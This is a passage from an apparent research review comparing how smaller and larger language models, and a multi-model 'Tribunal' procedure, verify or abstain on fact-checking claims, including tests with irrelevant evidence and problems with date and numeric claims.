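One claim names two men who received eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence describes the attack and the sentences but doesn't name the men. The smaller model accepted the claim, as the dataset's annotators had, while the larger one answered "not enough information" because the names were missing. Under FEVER's rules the larger model would arguably be right, and its instructions asked for evidence of the whole claim. Pavlíček and colleagues had developed those instructions with the smaller model, which may have given that model an advantage.

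The smaller model gave 35 more right verdicts on decided claims than the larger model, and 22 more wrong ones. The larger model is better for a newsroom that would give up more than about 1.6 right verdicts to avoid one wrong one; otherwise the smaller model is better.

The team also removed the annotated evidence and left only passages written for other claims, so that a system should nearly always abstain. The smaller model still gave verdicts on 43 of the 300 claims, and the larger one on 21. Most of these verdicts matched the annotators', perhaps because the models remembered the facts or a passage happened to be relevant. This test didn't include the vote of five.

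### Dividing the work among roles

Pavlíček and colleagues also tested a procedure they call a Tribunal. Two models propose quotations for or against the claim, and a program checks that each quotation appears in the evidence. A third model, the auditor, decides what each quotation shows without knowing what it was supposed to show. The program then derives the verdict from the quotations that pass.

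With the 9-billion-parameter model in every role, the Tribunal got 164 claims right, fewer than the same model answering once. It abstained on 132 claims, including 63 that the single model had labelled correctly. Using the Tribunal's verdict when it reached one, and the single model's when it abstained, raised the total to 195, almost the same as the vote of five, with a similar amount of compute.

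Some of the abstentions came from the program's rules. One false claim put tourism at 24% of Kenya's economy. The evidence gave three figures between 8.2% and 10.9%, and three of the models working alone refuted the claim, but every version of the Tribunal abstained. In the version that Pavlíček and colleagues describe, the auditor also found that the figures refuted the claim, but a rule allowed numerical comparisons only if the claim stated the period, which this one didn't. Rules for dates and quantities that prevent wrong verdicts can therefore also block correct ones.

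Changing the auditor affected the Tribunal's verdicts about twice as much as changing the models that proposed quotations. Neither a larger auditor nor one from a different model family was more reliable. The Gemma model made much the same mistakes as the larger Qwen model when each worked alone.

### No test on the 2019 attacks

None of these studies tested models on SubsetNum or multi-hop temporal claims. QuanTemp and the CheckThat! tasks include claims about dates, but have no separate results for claims that need a bridge entity and a comparison of times. Aarnes and Setty warn that their training may not prevent errors on claims that require date arithmetic.

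Sampling several verdicts and voting on them wouldn't help when the search misses a relevant page, because every verdict would be based on the same incomplete evidence.

Because the Nerva and Harrison claims contain no numbers, training examples for them would have to alter the relation or the evidence, as in VitaminC. For example, changing Huelva's area from 10,148 km² to 400,000 km² would make the province larger than Madhya Pradesh and change the right verdict from "refuted" to "not enough information". Changing the year of Harrison's death from 1841 to 1811 would turn a supported claim into a refuted one. A model that answered from memory would get these altered examples wrong.
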